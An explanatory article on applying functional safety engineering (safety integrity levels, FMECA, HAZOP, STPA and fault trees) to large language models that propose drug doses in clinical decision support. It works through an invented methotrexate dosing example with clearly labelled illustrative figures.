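# Applying functional safety methods to large language models in clinical decision support

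## The basic concepts of functional safety and clinical language models

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protective systems that act when something goes wrong, such as the circuit that stops a factory press when a hand comes too near. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Engineers decide how reliable each protective system must be, then produce evidence that it meets that requirement. The process, rail and machinery industries have done this for decades, first with relays and valves and later with software.

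Doctors now use large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text and answer questions in ordinary language, for advice on tests, diagnoses and drugs. A wrong answer that a doctor acts on can injure a patient. This section first explains the terms of functional safety using a pressure tank, because they are easier to learn that way than on a language model.

### A tank, a trip and a relief valve

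*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, meaning injury or damage to property or the environment. For example, if a steel tank in a chemical plant holds a flammable liquid under pressure, the pressurised liquid is the hazard. The tank can stand for thirty years without hurting anyone, because a hazard causes harm only when some event exposes people to it. If the pressure rises above what the steel can withstand while people are working nearby, those people are in a hazardous situation.

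Risk combines how often an event happens with how bad its consequences are. When both can be expressed as numbers, engineers commonly multiply frequency by severity, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes. A plant owner compares the result with the level of risk that the company or its regulator will tolerate, and has to add protection if the risk is too high.

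This tank has two protections besides its ordinary pressure control. The high-pressure trip consists of a sensor, a small computer that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve that shuts off the feed. The relief valve is purely mechanical. Above a certain pressure, its spring compresses and the tank vents. A safety function is a defined action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. Closing the feed when the pressure passes the limit is a safety function. A demand is an occasion when that action is needed.

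The trip can fail in two ways. It may shut the feed unnecessarily, which interrupts production but endangers nobody, or it may do nothing when the pressure is too high. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the trip fails in the second, dangerous way when the pressure is too high. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, and it is how many times less often the accident happens with the trip than without it.

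Lundteigen works through a function with a PFD of 0.005. It may fail at most once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, the accident that used to threaten every year now threatens once in 200 years, so the risk reduction factor is 200. Now add the relief valve and suppose, purely for illustration, that it fails once in 100 demands:

1 demand a year × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 accidents a year, or one in 20,000 years.

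In design, the owner usually does this calculation in reverse, starting from the accident frequency that the company will tolerate. Dividing that frequency by the demand rate and by the PFD of the relief valve gives the PFD that the trip must achieve. For a tolerable frequency of one accident in 20,000 years, the target is 0.005.

The multiplication holds only if the protections fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the demand, as Jahanian stresses. If the sensor and the relief valve share one pipe to the tank and the pipe clogs, both fail together, and the true frequency is much higher than once in 20,000 years.

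Both devices are preventive because they make the accident less frequent. An earth wall around the tank would limit the damage without changing how often the accident happens. Safety engineers call this mitigation.

Engineers calculate a hardware device's probability of failure on demand (PFD) from failure records and test intervals. Suppose a valve seizes at a rate λ, a seized valve looks the same as a healthy one, and technicians test it every τ hours. A valve that seizes between tests stays seized, on average, for half the interval. The fraction of time it is seized, and therefore the probability that it fails when needed, is roughly λτ/2. With an invented rate of one failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044. Testing twice as often halves it. The formula assumes that the device works until it breaks and that the test reveals the break.

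### Safety integrity levels

The central standard in the field is IEC 61508, which covers safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable equipment carries out. It covers the trip but not the purely mechanical relief valve, though engineers still count the risk reduction the valve provides. IEC 61508 sorts the required reliability of a safety function into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two numerical bands, and which one applies depends on how often demands arise.

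| SIL | PFD, for functions needed at most once a year | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
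| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The trip, with a PFD of 0.005, falls in the SIL 2 band. An hourly rate of 10⁻⁵, the loosest limit of SIL 1, means one dangerous failure in about 11 years of running, and a rate of 10⁻⁹, the strict end of SIL 4, means one in about 114,000 years.

The second band exists because the PFD stops being informative when demands are frequent. A trip that faces one demand in ten years can fail, stay broken for months and be repaired before anyone needs it, so what matters is the probability that a demand arrives while it is broken. If a machine stops every minute, its brakes are needed within a minute of failing, so accidents happen about as often as the brakes fail.

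IEC also does not allow any single system to claim a target failure measure below the lower limit of SIL 4. According to a note in the final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997), these figures were the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, but many railway signalling functions have this rating. A function that needs to reduce risk by a factor of less than ten falls below SIL 1.

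A SIL also determines how strictly engineers must work. Lundteigen explains that a PFD gives a designer little guidance on which programming methods, procedures or tools to use, and that it leaves out some kinds of failure. So each level has its own list of measures. For example, IEC highly recommends automated checks of error-prone parts of a programming language for SIL 3 and 4, but makes no such recommendation for SIL 1 and 2.

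### Random and systematic failure

Most of the failures that a PFD leaves out are systematic. IEC 61508 distinguishes systematic failures from random hardware failures, and *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, reproduces the definitions. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as fatigue in a spring or corrosion of a contact. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation removes it.

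Suppose an engineer types 16 bar instead of 10 as the limit in the trip's computer. The trip will not activate at pressures between 10 and 16 bar. Nothing has worn out, and a new computer with the same settings would fail in the same way. Adding a second, identical trip would be a good defence against a seized valve, but it gives no protection against this fault. All software faults are of this kind because code does not wear out.

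Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures statistically. A manufacturer with ten thousand valves in service can count how many seize in a year and expect a similar number from the next ten thousand. This does not work for a design error, because every copy has it and nobody knows how often the conditions that trigger it will occur in operation. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. IEC nevertheless lets an engineer claim that a function achieves its target if the work has met all the requirements of the standard.

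For software, the number attached to a SIL rests on a convention. The 1997 draft already stated that engineers can check only the hardware part by calculation and must use judgment for the rest. The IEC bases the required measures on industrial experience, which is a reasonable basis for a safety controller whose makers have built many like it, but a weaker one for a technology with a short record.

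Morgan was dissatisfied with the definitions. He thought the first was incomplete and gave the example of stray photons flipping a bit in a computer's memory. His objection also matters for language models, because their answers can vary by chance even when no part has degraded.

### From fault trees to programmable systems

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s while working on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. Engineers can use it to calculate the probability of the event from the probabilities of the causes. The method suited systems made of parts with known failure rates.

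Lundteigen recounts that until the 1980s, plants built their safety logic from electromechanical relays, which engineers could follow and verify. Many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. Software was less transparent than wiring and easy to alter, its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and there was no accepted method for developing it. People now raise much the same objections to language models.

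Industry addresses the functional safety of conventional software through a standard, IEC 61508. IEC published the first edition in 1998 and later replaced it with the edition now in force, IEC (2010). The catalogue entry for the third edition, IEC (2026), shows the vote closing on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication early in 2027. The new edition will address artificial intelligence. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting it in safety functions at all.

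### How a language model answers a clinical question

When a clinician types a question, the software around the model usually adds the vendor's standing instructions, extracts from the patient's record, and perhaps passages that a search program has found in a guideline. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a neural network, uses the sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

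*Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), a presentation to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration, illustrated next-word prediction with an unfinished sentence about the blood-brain barrier. The candidates after "semi-permeable" included "membrane", "barrier" and "interface". The most probable word is also the right one here, which is how these models come to give good answers to a very wide range of medical questions. They generate doses in the same way. If the text so far ends in "start with", then "5 mg" and "50 mg" both have some probability, and the generation loop itself does not consult a table of doses.

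Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some can call a calculator or a drug database. This helps, but the same token-by-token process determines whether the model calls a tool and how it uses the result.

Most systems draw the next token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can make the software always choose the most probable token. This removes most of the variation, but if the resulting answer is wrong, the same input will repeatedly produce the same error. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Bitterman lists this extreme sensitivity to phrasing among the risks, along with updates that change a model without its users' knowledge.

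The probabilities come from training, which Bitterman divides into pre-training, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Pre-training gradually adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it predicts the next token in a vast body of text. Instruction tuning teaches it to carry out requests such as "summarize this clinic note". In preference tuning, people choose between alternative outputs, and the parameters are adjusted to make outputs like the chosen ones more likely. No one writes down what the model should do in each case at any stage. Lundteigen says of AI systems generally that the specification is implicit in the training data. Engineers cannot review the result line by line as they would a conventional program.

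Under the IEC definitions, a wrong dose from such a model is a systematic failure, because the cause lies in the parameters and the input rather than in a degraded part. It can still look like a random failure because the model samples its output at random, so the error might appear in only one run out of fifty. The formula for the seized valve does not apply because the model does not break at a particular moment, and no periodic test restores it to working order.

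### Language models in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations while they decide on care. For decades it relied mostly on fixed rules, such as a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy. Hospitals first used language models largely for paperwork. In November 2024 Bitterman described the models' current and emerging roles as drafting replies to patients' messages, turning recorded consultations into notes and summarizing charts, and listed decision support as a potential use.

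*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts LLMs among the most rapidly adopted CDS tools in history. It cites figures that two-thirds of American physicians use LLMs and that one in five routinely consults them for a second opinion. The larger figure partly reflects note-taking tools and features inside record systems, so the one in five is the better guide to use in decision support. The paper also quotes an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans would in 2025 receive care from a physician who had used a clinical AI platform of this kind. This estimate counts patients whose doctor has used a tool, which is a much looser measure than the number of decisions a tool has influenced.

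The health sector has its own safety standards, and a developer or hospital will meet these before IEC 61508:

- ISO 14971 describes how the manufacturer of a medical device identifies hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and keeps watch on them once the device is in use.
- IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical device software, with stricter requirements where a failure could cause worse injury.
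- DCB0129 requires suppliers of health IT systems to the National Health Service (NHS) in England to manage clinical risk and document the argument for safety.
- DCB0160 places the corresponding duties on the organisation that deploys and uses the system.

None of the four attaches a numerical failure target to a protective function in the way that the SIL table does.

### The running example: a model that proposes drug doses

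We use one invented system as an example throughout. A doctor on a hospital ward asks an LLM for the dose of a drug. The model receives the patient's record and proposes an amount and an interval. A conventional program, the rule check, compares the proposal with fixed limits for that drug, adjusted for the patient's weight and kidney function, and blocks any proposal outside them. A clinician reads each proposal that passes and orders, changes or rejects it. The rule check and the clinician are both barriers. A barrier is any check, by software or a person, meant to stop a dangerous answer before it harms the patient. An answer is dangerous if acting on it could harm the patient, whether because of what it says or what it omits, such as an instruction to stop another drug.

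| Term | Tank | Dose-proposing model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flammable liquid under pressure | A wrong dose |
| Hazardous situation | People near a tank at excessive pressure | A clinician has ordered the wrong dose |
| Harm | Burns, blast injuries | Poisoning, or an untreated illness |
| Demand | The pressure passes the limit | A dangerous answer reaches a barrier |
| Protection | Trip, then relief valve | Rule check, then clinician |
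| PFD | Chance that the trip does nothing at excessive pressure | Chance that the barrier lets a dangerous answer through |

In this arrangement, the LLM corresponds to the tank and its ordinary controls. It creates the demands on the protective barriers, which are the rule check and the clinician. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the model produces a dangerous answer and what share of those answers each barrier misses. Whether any of these parts could achieve a safety integrity level (SIL) is a separate question.

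The two columns of the table differ in places. Excessive pressure in a well-run tank is rare, whereas a busy hospital could send its dose checker a dangerous proposal every week. The checker therefore belongs among the functions that IEC grades by dangerous failures per hour. Another difference is that the last barrier in the hospital is a person. IEC's draft third edition accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system but does not consider the human-factor requirements in detail, and no data sheet gives a failure rate for a tired doctor at the end of a night shift.

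## Finding the ways a clinical model can cause harm

The calculation for the pressure tank began with an event that somebody had already identified, the pressure rising too high. Engineers cannot estimate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for an event nobody has thought of, and the calculated risk leaves that event out, however often it happens. They therefore begin with a hazard analysis, in which people who know the equipment and the work go through the system piece by piece and write down what could go wrong.

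"The model gives a wrong dose" is a poor entry for such a list, because a designer cannot tell from it what to prevent. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, a report on the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) from MIT and the company Synensys, ask for at least three pieces of information: the part of the system involved, what it does, and the context in which that is unsafe. Their example is a physician who prescribes a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. Prescribing by itself is not the hazard, since no hospital wants to eliminate it. (They use "hazard" for a state of the system that can lead to a loss, which is closer to what the tank example called a hazardous situation.)

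A better entry comes from a case in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a procedure for reviewing failures of clinical AI. Patients take low-dose methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, and taking it every day can destroy their bone marrow and kill them. In the case, a patient's medication history arrived incomplete, a pill bottle from elsewhere listed daily dosing, and the AI tool relied on the bottle's label.

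Suppose the same thing happens to the invented dosing model, and it proposes 10 mg every day (70 mg a week) instead of 10 mg once a week. The rule check in this example blocks any single dose above 25 mg, so it lets the proposal through. Three established methods of hazard analysis could each identify this event in a different way.

### Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis

In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the team splits a process into steps and asks how each step can fail. A failure mode is the way a step fails, as distinct from the cause and effect of the failure. The team then scores every failure mode to decide which ones to deal with first.

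Hospitals already use the method on their own work. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to improve safety* describes how a group that included oncology nurses and risk managers applied it in 2022 to the prescribing and administration of cancer drugs in the Veneto region of Italy. In a typical scoring scheme, described in *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, a team rates probability, severity and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000. A high detection score usually means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time.

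Here are two rows for the dosing model. All the scores are illustrative.

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Model states the interval | Model adds advice for the patient |
| Failure mode | Methotrexate daily instead of weekly | No advice to take a painkiller with food |
| Cause | Wrong interval in the record | Advice missing from the guideline extract |
| Effect | Bone marrow failure, possibly death | Indigestion |
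| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 3 | 9 |
| Detectability | 7 | 8 |
| Product | 189 | 216 |

Going by the product, the team should deal with the indigestion first. But the scores are ordinal, which means they give an order without measuring the distances between scores. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad. The team could just as well have squared all its severity scores, since squaring keeps the failures in the same order of severity. Row A would then have a product of 81 × 3 × 7 = 1,701 and row B one of 9 × 9 × 8 = 648, which reverses the ranking even though nothing about the drugs or the patients has changed.

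Occurrence scores also distort the product. If each step on the scale stands for a tenfold increase in frequency, moving from 8 to 9 makes the failure ten times as common but raises the product by only an eighth. The tank calculation avoided these problems because it multiplied the number of demands per year by two probabilities to get accidents per year. The 189 in row A has no unit, so it cannot be compared with a tolerable accident rate. A team using FMECA does better to act on every row with a possibly fatal effect, whatever its product, and to use the scores only to sort the rest.

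The scores also depend on who gives them. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, a study of a COVID vaccination campaign, names the "unavoidably subjective" choice of failure modes and scores as the method's main limitation. Its team tried to reduce this subjectivity by using explicit criteria and discussing every failure together.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, tested how far reviewers agree when assessing text from a language model. Eight experts from several disciplines listed failure modes based on the literature and their own discussions, and adapted occurrence, severity and detectability to five-point scales. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B then wrote 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently,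 in two rounds.

The final scheme has 14 failure modes. Agreement among the reviewers improved between the rounds, reaching what the paper describes as moderate to substantial for identifying failure modes and good for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers rated the scheme's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted standard questionnaire.

This is useful evidence that clinicians can apply a shared list to generated text with reasonable consistency, but it is weaker evidence about risk. The team assessed agreement on failure modes, severity and detectability but not on occurrence, the factor closest to a probability. Thirty-six summaries of four patients are too few to show how often a rare failure happens. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they caught everything, since they may all have overlooked the same omission.

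Omissions are easy to overlook. *CARE* (2026) describes software that marks possible omissions and invented statements in medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, clinicians working without the software found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, they found 60.3% themselves, and they and the software together found 79.0%. Detectability therefore depends partly on the screen and the working arrangements, so a team's detectability score for a failure mode holds only for the set-up in which the team assigned it.

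The deeper difficulty is that free text can fail in far more ways than a valve. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and a competent team will list all three. Fourteen categories of bad text are convenient for sorting errors, but errors in the same category can differ greatly in severity. "Omission", to take a generic example, would cover both the missing advice about food and a missing instruction to stop a drug that reacts dangerously with methotrexate, so a severity score for the whole category would mean very little. The team has to score particular omissions for particular patients, and there are far more cases than it has time to score. In FMECA, the team also assesses failures one at a time, so it can easily miss two small errors that are dangerous only in combination.

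### Guide words for a text answer

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team imagines how a process could depart from what should happen. The team combines each quantity in the design with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For example, when the team combines "more" with the flow into a tank, they ask what could make too much liquid enter and may identify a stuck valve or a wrong setting.

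*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, applies a version of HAZOP to a prototype chatbot for women with diabetes in pregnancy. The chatbot asks for the patient's weight and trimester, then calculates her total daily insulin dose by multiplying her weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for the first, second or third trimester.

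Aftab drew the conversation as a sequence of messages and applied the guide words to each. Applying "less" to the message with the weight produced a case in which the program reads 70 kg as 7, and applying "no" to the message with the dose produced one in which the patient gets no answer. In the worst case, which came from "other than", a patient gives her weight as 154 pounds and the program reads the number as kilograms. She weighs 70 kg, so the formula should give 63 units a day in the third trimester, but it gives 138.6.

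Aftab rated that deviation catastrophic and the other selected deviations major. He rated only severity because early analyses seldom have good data on likelihood. To address the confusion of units, he recommended that the chatbot state the unit it expects or be able to convert units. He also derived a requirement that it repeat the weight and trimester back to the patient before calculating. In this accident, the part of the program that does the arithmetic works correctly but receives a wrong number from the part that interprets the patient's words.

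The same words apply to a text answer. Suppose the right answer for the arthritis patient is methotrexate 10 mg by mouth once a week, with an instruction to stop trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can make methotrexate more toxic.

| Guide word | Deviation in the answer | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No instruction to stop trimethoprim | Bone marrow damage from the combination |
| More | 100 mg instead of 10 mg | Overdose |
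| Less | 1 mg instead of 10 mg | Untreated arthritis |
| As well as | Correct dose, plus a remark that the patient may take extra tablets on bad days | Overdose that the stated dose conceals |
| Other than | Once a day instead of once a week | Sevenfold weekly overdose |

A check on the size of a single dose would miss the errors in the first and last rows. A team that started with the rule check and its limits might never have listed them.

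However, HAZOP needs quantities to which the guide words can apply. The insulin chatbot has two inputs and one output, so Aftab could work through them all. A language model's answer has no fixed list of quantities. The team can pick out the drug, amount, unit, route, interval and warnings, but the model may also add a sentence about something else. "Other than" covers that sentence, but it is so broad that it covers everything. The guide words also fit poorly when each statement is true but the emphasis is wrong. For example, an answer may recommend the right dose and mention in its last line that some clinicians would check kidney function first. A hurried doctor may not act on that warning.

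Designers can narrow the problem by making the model fill in separate fields for drug, amount, unit and interval. A team can then apply the guide words to each field. The explanation next to the fields is still free text, however, and it may be what persuades the doctor.

Guide words identify deviations but not their causes, so Aftab built a taxonomy of failure modes to help find them. He adapted its four main classes (software, hardware, user and environment) from a model in aviation safety. He divided software failures by stage: recognising speech, understanding it, deciding what to do and writing the reply. A speech recogniser that turns benazepril, a blood-pressure drug, into Benadryl, an allergy medicine, fails at the first stage. If a patient has just said she takes lisinopril for her blood pressure and a chatbot recommends the decongestant Sudafed, the chatbot fails at the third stage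 because it has lost the context.

The taxonomy also separates misunderstanding from non-understanding, which resembles the tank trip's two ways of failing. A program that replies that it does not understand is a nuisance, like a trip that shuts the feed unnecessarily, but one that confidently misinterprets the words can do harm. Aftab demonstrated misunderstanding with a classifier that assigned sentences to 25 medical symptoms and was right 99.4% of the time on medical test sentences. Because it had to choose a symptom for any sentence, it classified a question about a microwave warranty as "skin issue".

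Aftab designed the taxonomy mainly for chatbots built as a chain of separate modules. In a large language model, one network interprets the question, chooses a recommendation and writes it out. The taxonomy's descriptions of failure still apply, because a reviewer can see that an answer does not account for the patient's other drugs. But the reviewer usually cannot trace the error to a module, so much of the guidance on what to repair no longer applies. Aftab later turned the hazards into requirements and then into a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe). The parts of those steps that concern the model depend on tracing errors to modules.

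### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that do not begin with a broken part. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. It then draws the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or programs, with arrows for the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, or control action, the team considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the clinician's order in the dosing example, these might be:

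- The clinician rejects a sound proposal and orders nothing for a patient who needs the drug.
- The clinician orders methotrexate daily for a patient who should take it weekly.
- The clinician orders the right dose before the kidney result has arrived.
- The clinician leaves the order running after the patient's kidneys begin to fail.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. In the daily methotrexate example, the model copied the interval in the record, as instructed. The rule check was designed only to compare the single dose with its limit, and it found the dose acceptable. The clinician knew that a check existed, assumed that it covered the interval too, and looked only at the amount. An FMECA of the rule check would have found no fault, because the check worked as designed. The danger came from the clinician's mistaken belief about what the check covered,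 and the STPA diagram shows the team where to look for such beliefs.

Leveson and colleagues report an analysis of this kind at the VHA, part of the largest integrated health system in the United States. The health system uses two electronic record systems with more than 400 interfaces to other software, and veterans now receive nearly half their care elsewhere, so patient histories may routinely be incomplete, as in the methotrexate case. The team examined how the VHA manages its decision support and found "a large number of system flaws" that led to hazardous behaviour.

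One problem they describe concerns the rules in the decision support software. The VHA records the purpose of each rule when it approves the rule but does not link the record to the rule, so clinicians and technicians who repair or update the rule years later have trouble finding out why it exists. No component has failed, and inspecting the rule would not reveal the problem. Hospitals that use language models may face a similar problem with the vendor's standing instructions, where a sentence that somebody added after an incident can look superfluous to the next person who edits them.

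Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a clinician reading the output of a diagnostic AI. They started with five control actions, such as the clinician verifying the diagnosis, and derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In some scenarios the software gives a misleading diagnosis or an unclear explanation, while in others the clinician accepts a diagnosis without reviewing it or disregards the AI altogether. They derived six design guidelines from these scenarios and built a prototype screen with a confidence score, reminders to verify, and a summary written by a language model.

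Hagiwara and colleagues rate STPA as modelling the interaction between people and AI explicitly, and HAZOP as doing so only moderately. They judged this from the literature and did not run both methods on the same system. They write that their procedure ensures coverage of the full space of interaction failures relevant to the workflow, but also that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, which is the safer claim. No clinicians have yet tried the screen in a study, and the researchers warn that users may rely on the short summary and skip the evidence underneath.

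The analysis also excluded algorithmic failures and data quality. That was a reasonable way to limit the work, but it shows a weakness of STPA for language models. One of the 12 entries is that the system provides an incorrect or misleading diagnosis. In a dosing system, the equivalent entry would cover every wrong dose of every drug for every patient. STPA is good at revealing how a wrong answer gets past people and programs, but it gives little help in predicting which wrong answers the model will produce. Guide words help more with that prediction, at least for the parts of the answer that a team can separate into fields.

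### Accidents without failures, and hazards without numbers

Leveson objects that much traditional safety work treats safety as reliability. She and her colleagues argue that better reliability often does little or nothing for safety, and give the example of a hospital system that reliably prevents allergy information from reaching the pharmacist. Every component may work as designed while patients are still in danger, and making the components more reliable would only make the dangerous behaviour more consistent.

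The objection weakens any figure that engineers calculate only from component failures. A rule check that hangs or crashes once in 100,000 requests looks excellent by that measure, even if it lets through every order for 10 mg of methotrexate daily because it doesn't check the dosing interval. Functional safety classifies that missing check as a systematic failure.

Part of the dispute depends on what counts as a failure. The rule check met its specification, but for this kind of order it failed completely at its purpose, which is to stop dangerous answers. A PFD that counts the dangerous answers a barrier lets through would include the methotrexate case, if somebody thought to put it in the test set. Leveson's argument is therefore more a reason to distrust a PFD based on a poor list of hazards than to abandon the measure.

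The claim she and her colleagues make, that virtually every industry except health care uses formal hazard analysis, is too broad. *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance* reports that a hospital accreditation body requires FMECA, and ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to identify hazards. The claim is more accurate for hospital software in the United States, most of which does not have to be designed or certified for safety unless it counts as a medical device.

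Functional safety engineers can reply that STPA does not measure how much risk remains. The diagnostic study lists 12 unsafe control actions but does not give their frequencies. Two hospitals could draw up identical lists even if one gives the wrong order ten times a year and the other once in ten years. A hospital that has fixed half the flaws on its list does not know whether it has removed half the risk or almost none of it. To decide whether to switch the system on, it needs an estimate that it can compare with a tolerable rate of harm. Fault trees, such as one published for medical machine learning in 2022, can supply that estimate if their input probabilities are sound.

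A hospital can use STPA and guide words to find the hazards and then measure how often they occur. The methotrexate scenario already provides a test, in which the hospital gives the model a set of records that contain a wrong interval and counts how many times it repeats the mistake. Defenders of STPA can argue that a misleading number is worse than none, and the two FMECA rows are a good example, but this argument applies only to bad numbers.

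## Building a fault tree from a wrong answer to patient harm

To estimate how many patients its listed hazards might injure in a year, the hospital has to trace each hazard to the harm it could cause and assign a probability to every step. In a fault tree analysis, the team works backward from the harm to its causes, rather than forward from a failed step to its effects as in an FMECA.

### Gates, basic events and cut sets

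The top event is the unwanted event at the top of the diagram. It should be specific enough for people to agree on whether it has happened, so "the tank bursts" is better than "the plant is unsafe". Engineers write its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those, until they reach basic events, whose probabilities they can estimate directly.

Gates join causes to the event above them. An AND gate means the event happens only if all its causes happen. For example, the tank bursts only if the pressure rises, the trip does nothing and the relief valve stays shut. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, as when the trip does nothing because its sensor, computer or feed valve has failed.

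For two causes with probabilities a and b, the formulas are:

- AND gate: a × b
- OR gate: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals a + b − ab

Both formulas require the causes to be independent, meaning that one cause happening does not change the probability of the other. If they are dependent, the AND gate needs a multiplied by the probability of the second cause given that the first has happened, and that conditional probability can be much larger than b. For the OR gate, the sum a + b is never below the true probability, even when the causes are dependent, so engineers can use it without underestimating the risk.

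Suppose the trip's sensor, computer and feed valve fail in 0.002, 0.001 and 0.002 of demands (invented figures). These add up to 0.005, the trip's PFD in the earlier example, while the exact formula gives 0.00499. Multiplying 0.005 by the relief valve's failure probability of 0.01 and by one demand a year gives 0.00005 bursts a year, as before. Only one input to an AND gate can be a frequency, here the demands per year. The others must be probabilities, because multiplying two frequencies gives a meaningless number per year squared.

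A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were absent. The tank has three, each consisting of high pressure, a stuck relief valve and one of the three faults in the trip. When the probabilities of the cut sets are small, their sum is a close upper estimate of the probability of the top event. Engineers also examine the cut sets without using probabilities, because a set with very few events marks a weak point.

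Cut sets are essential when one basic event appears in two branches. Suppose the pipe from the earlier example, which serves both the sensor and the relief valve, is clogged in 0.001 of demands. An engineer who adds the pipe to both branches and then multiplies gets 0.006 × 0.011 = 0.000066, or one burst in about 15,000 years. But a clogged pipe disables both protections, so high pressure and a clogged pipe form a cut set by themselves, with a probability of 0.001. The true total is about 0.00105, or one burst in roughly 950 years. The first calculation underestimates the burst rate by a factor of 16 because it treats the shared pipe as two independent pipes.

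Fault trees in practice are much bigger than this one. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose malfunctions, contains 126 trees from various fields, averaging 140 nodes each.

### The tree for the dosing model

For the dosing example, the top event is that a dose proposed by the model injures a patient.

```
A dose proposed by the model injures a patient
└─ AND
   ├─ The model gives a dangerous answer
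   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ The record or guideline extract is wrong
   │     └─ The model errs on correct input
   ├─ The rule check misses it
   ├─ The clinician misses it and orders the dose
   └─ The dose injures the patient
```

The numbers below are all illustrative. A hospital would have to measure the share of dangerous answers for its own model and patients.

| Step | Share of the row above | Number a year |
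|---|---|---|
| The model makes a recommendation | | 10,000 |
| The answer is dangerous | 2% | 200 |
| The rule check misses it | 30% | 60 |
| The clinician orders the dose | 20% | 12 |
| The patient comes to harm | 10% | 1.2 |

The two barriers together let through 6% of dangerous answers, which is a risk reduction factor of about 17.

Each percentage applies to the cases left over from the row above. The clinician misses 20% of the 60 dangerous answers that get past the rule check, but the miss rate across all 200 may differ. The check removes crude errors, such as a tenfold overdose, most of which a clinician would probably have noticed anyway. Multiplying the percentages is valid without assuming independence if the hospital measures the 20% on answers that have already passed the check. If it tests the check and the clinicians separately, multiplying the results assumes independence,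 and the estimate of 12 dangerous orders may be too low.

The 1.2 is also an average. If injuries occur independently, a hospital with this risk has about a 30% chance of having no injuries in a given year. One year without an injury is therefore poor evidence that the system is safe.

### Which input matters most

Since the result is a product, halving any of the four percentages halves the harm. The percentages differ in how much a change of one percentage point affects the harm and in how uncertain each is likely to be. The ranges in this table are invented too.

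| Input | Value | Harmed patients a year if it falls by one point | Possible range | Harmed patients a year across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 2% | 0.60 | 1–4% | 0.6–2.4 |
| Rule check misses | 30% | 1.16 | 20–40% | 0.8–1.6 |
| Clinician misses | 20% | 1.14 | 5–60% | 0.3–3.6 |
| Harm after the order | 10% | 1.08 | 5–20% | 0.6–2.4 |

A one-percentage-point reduction matters most for dangerous answers, because lowering their rate from 2% to 1% halves them. However, this comparison favors improving the model because it ignores difficulty, and that reduction may be far harder to achieve than lowering a rule check's failure rate from 30% to 29%.

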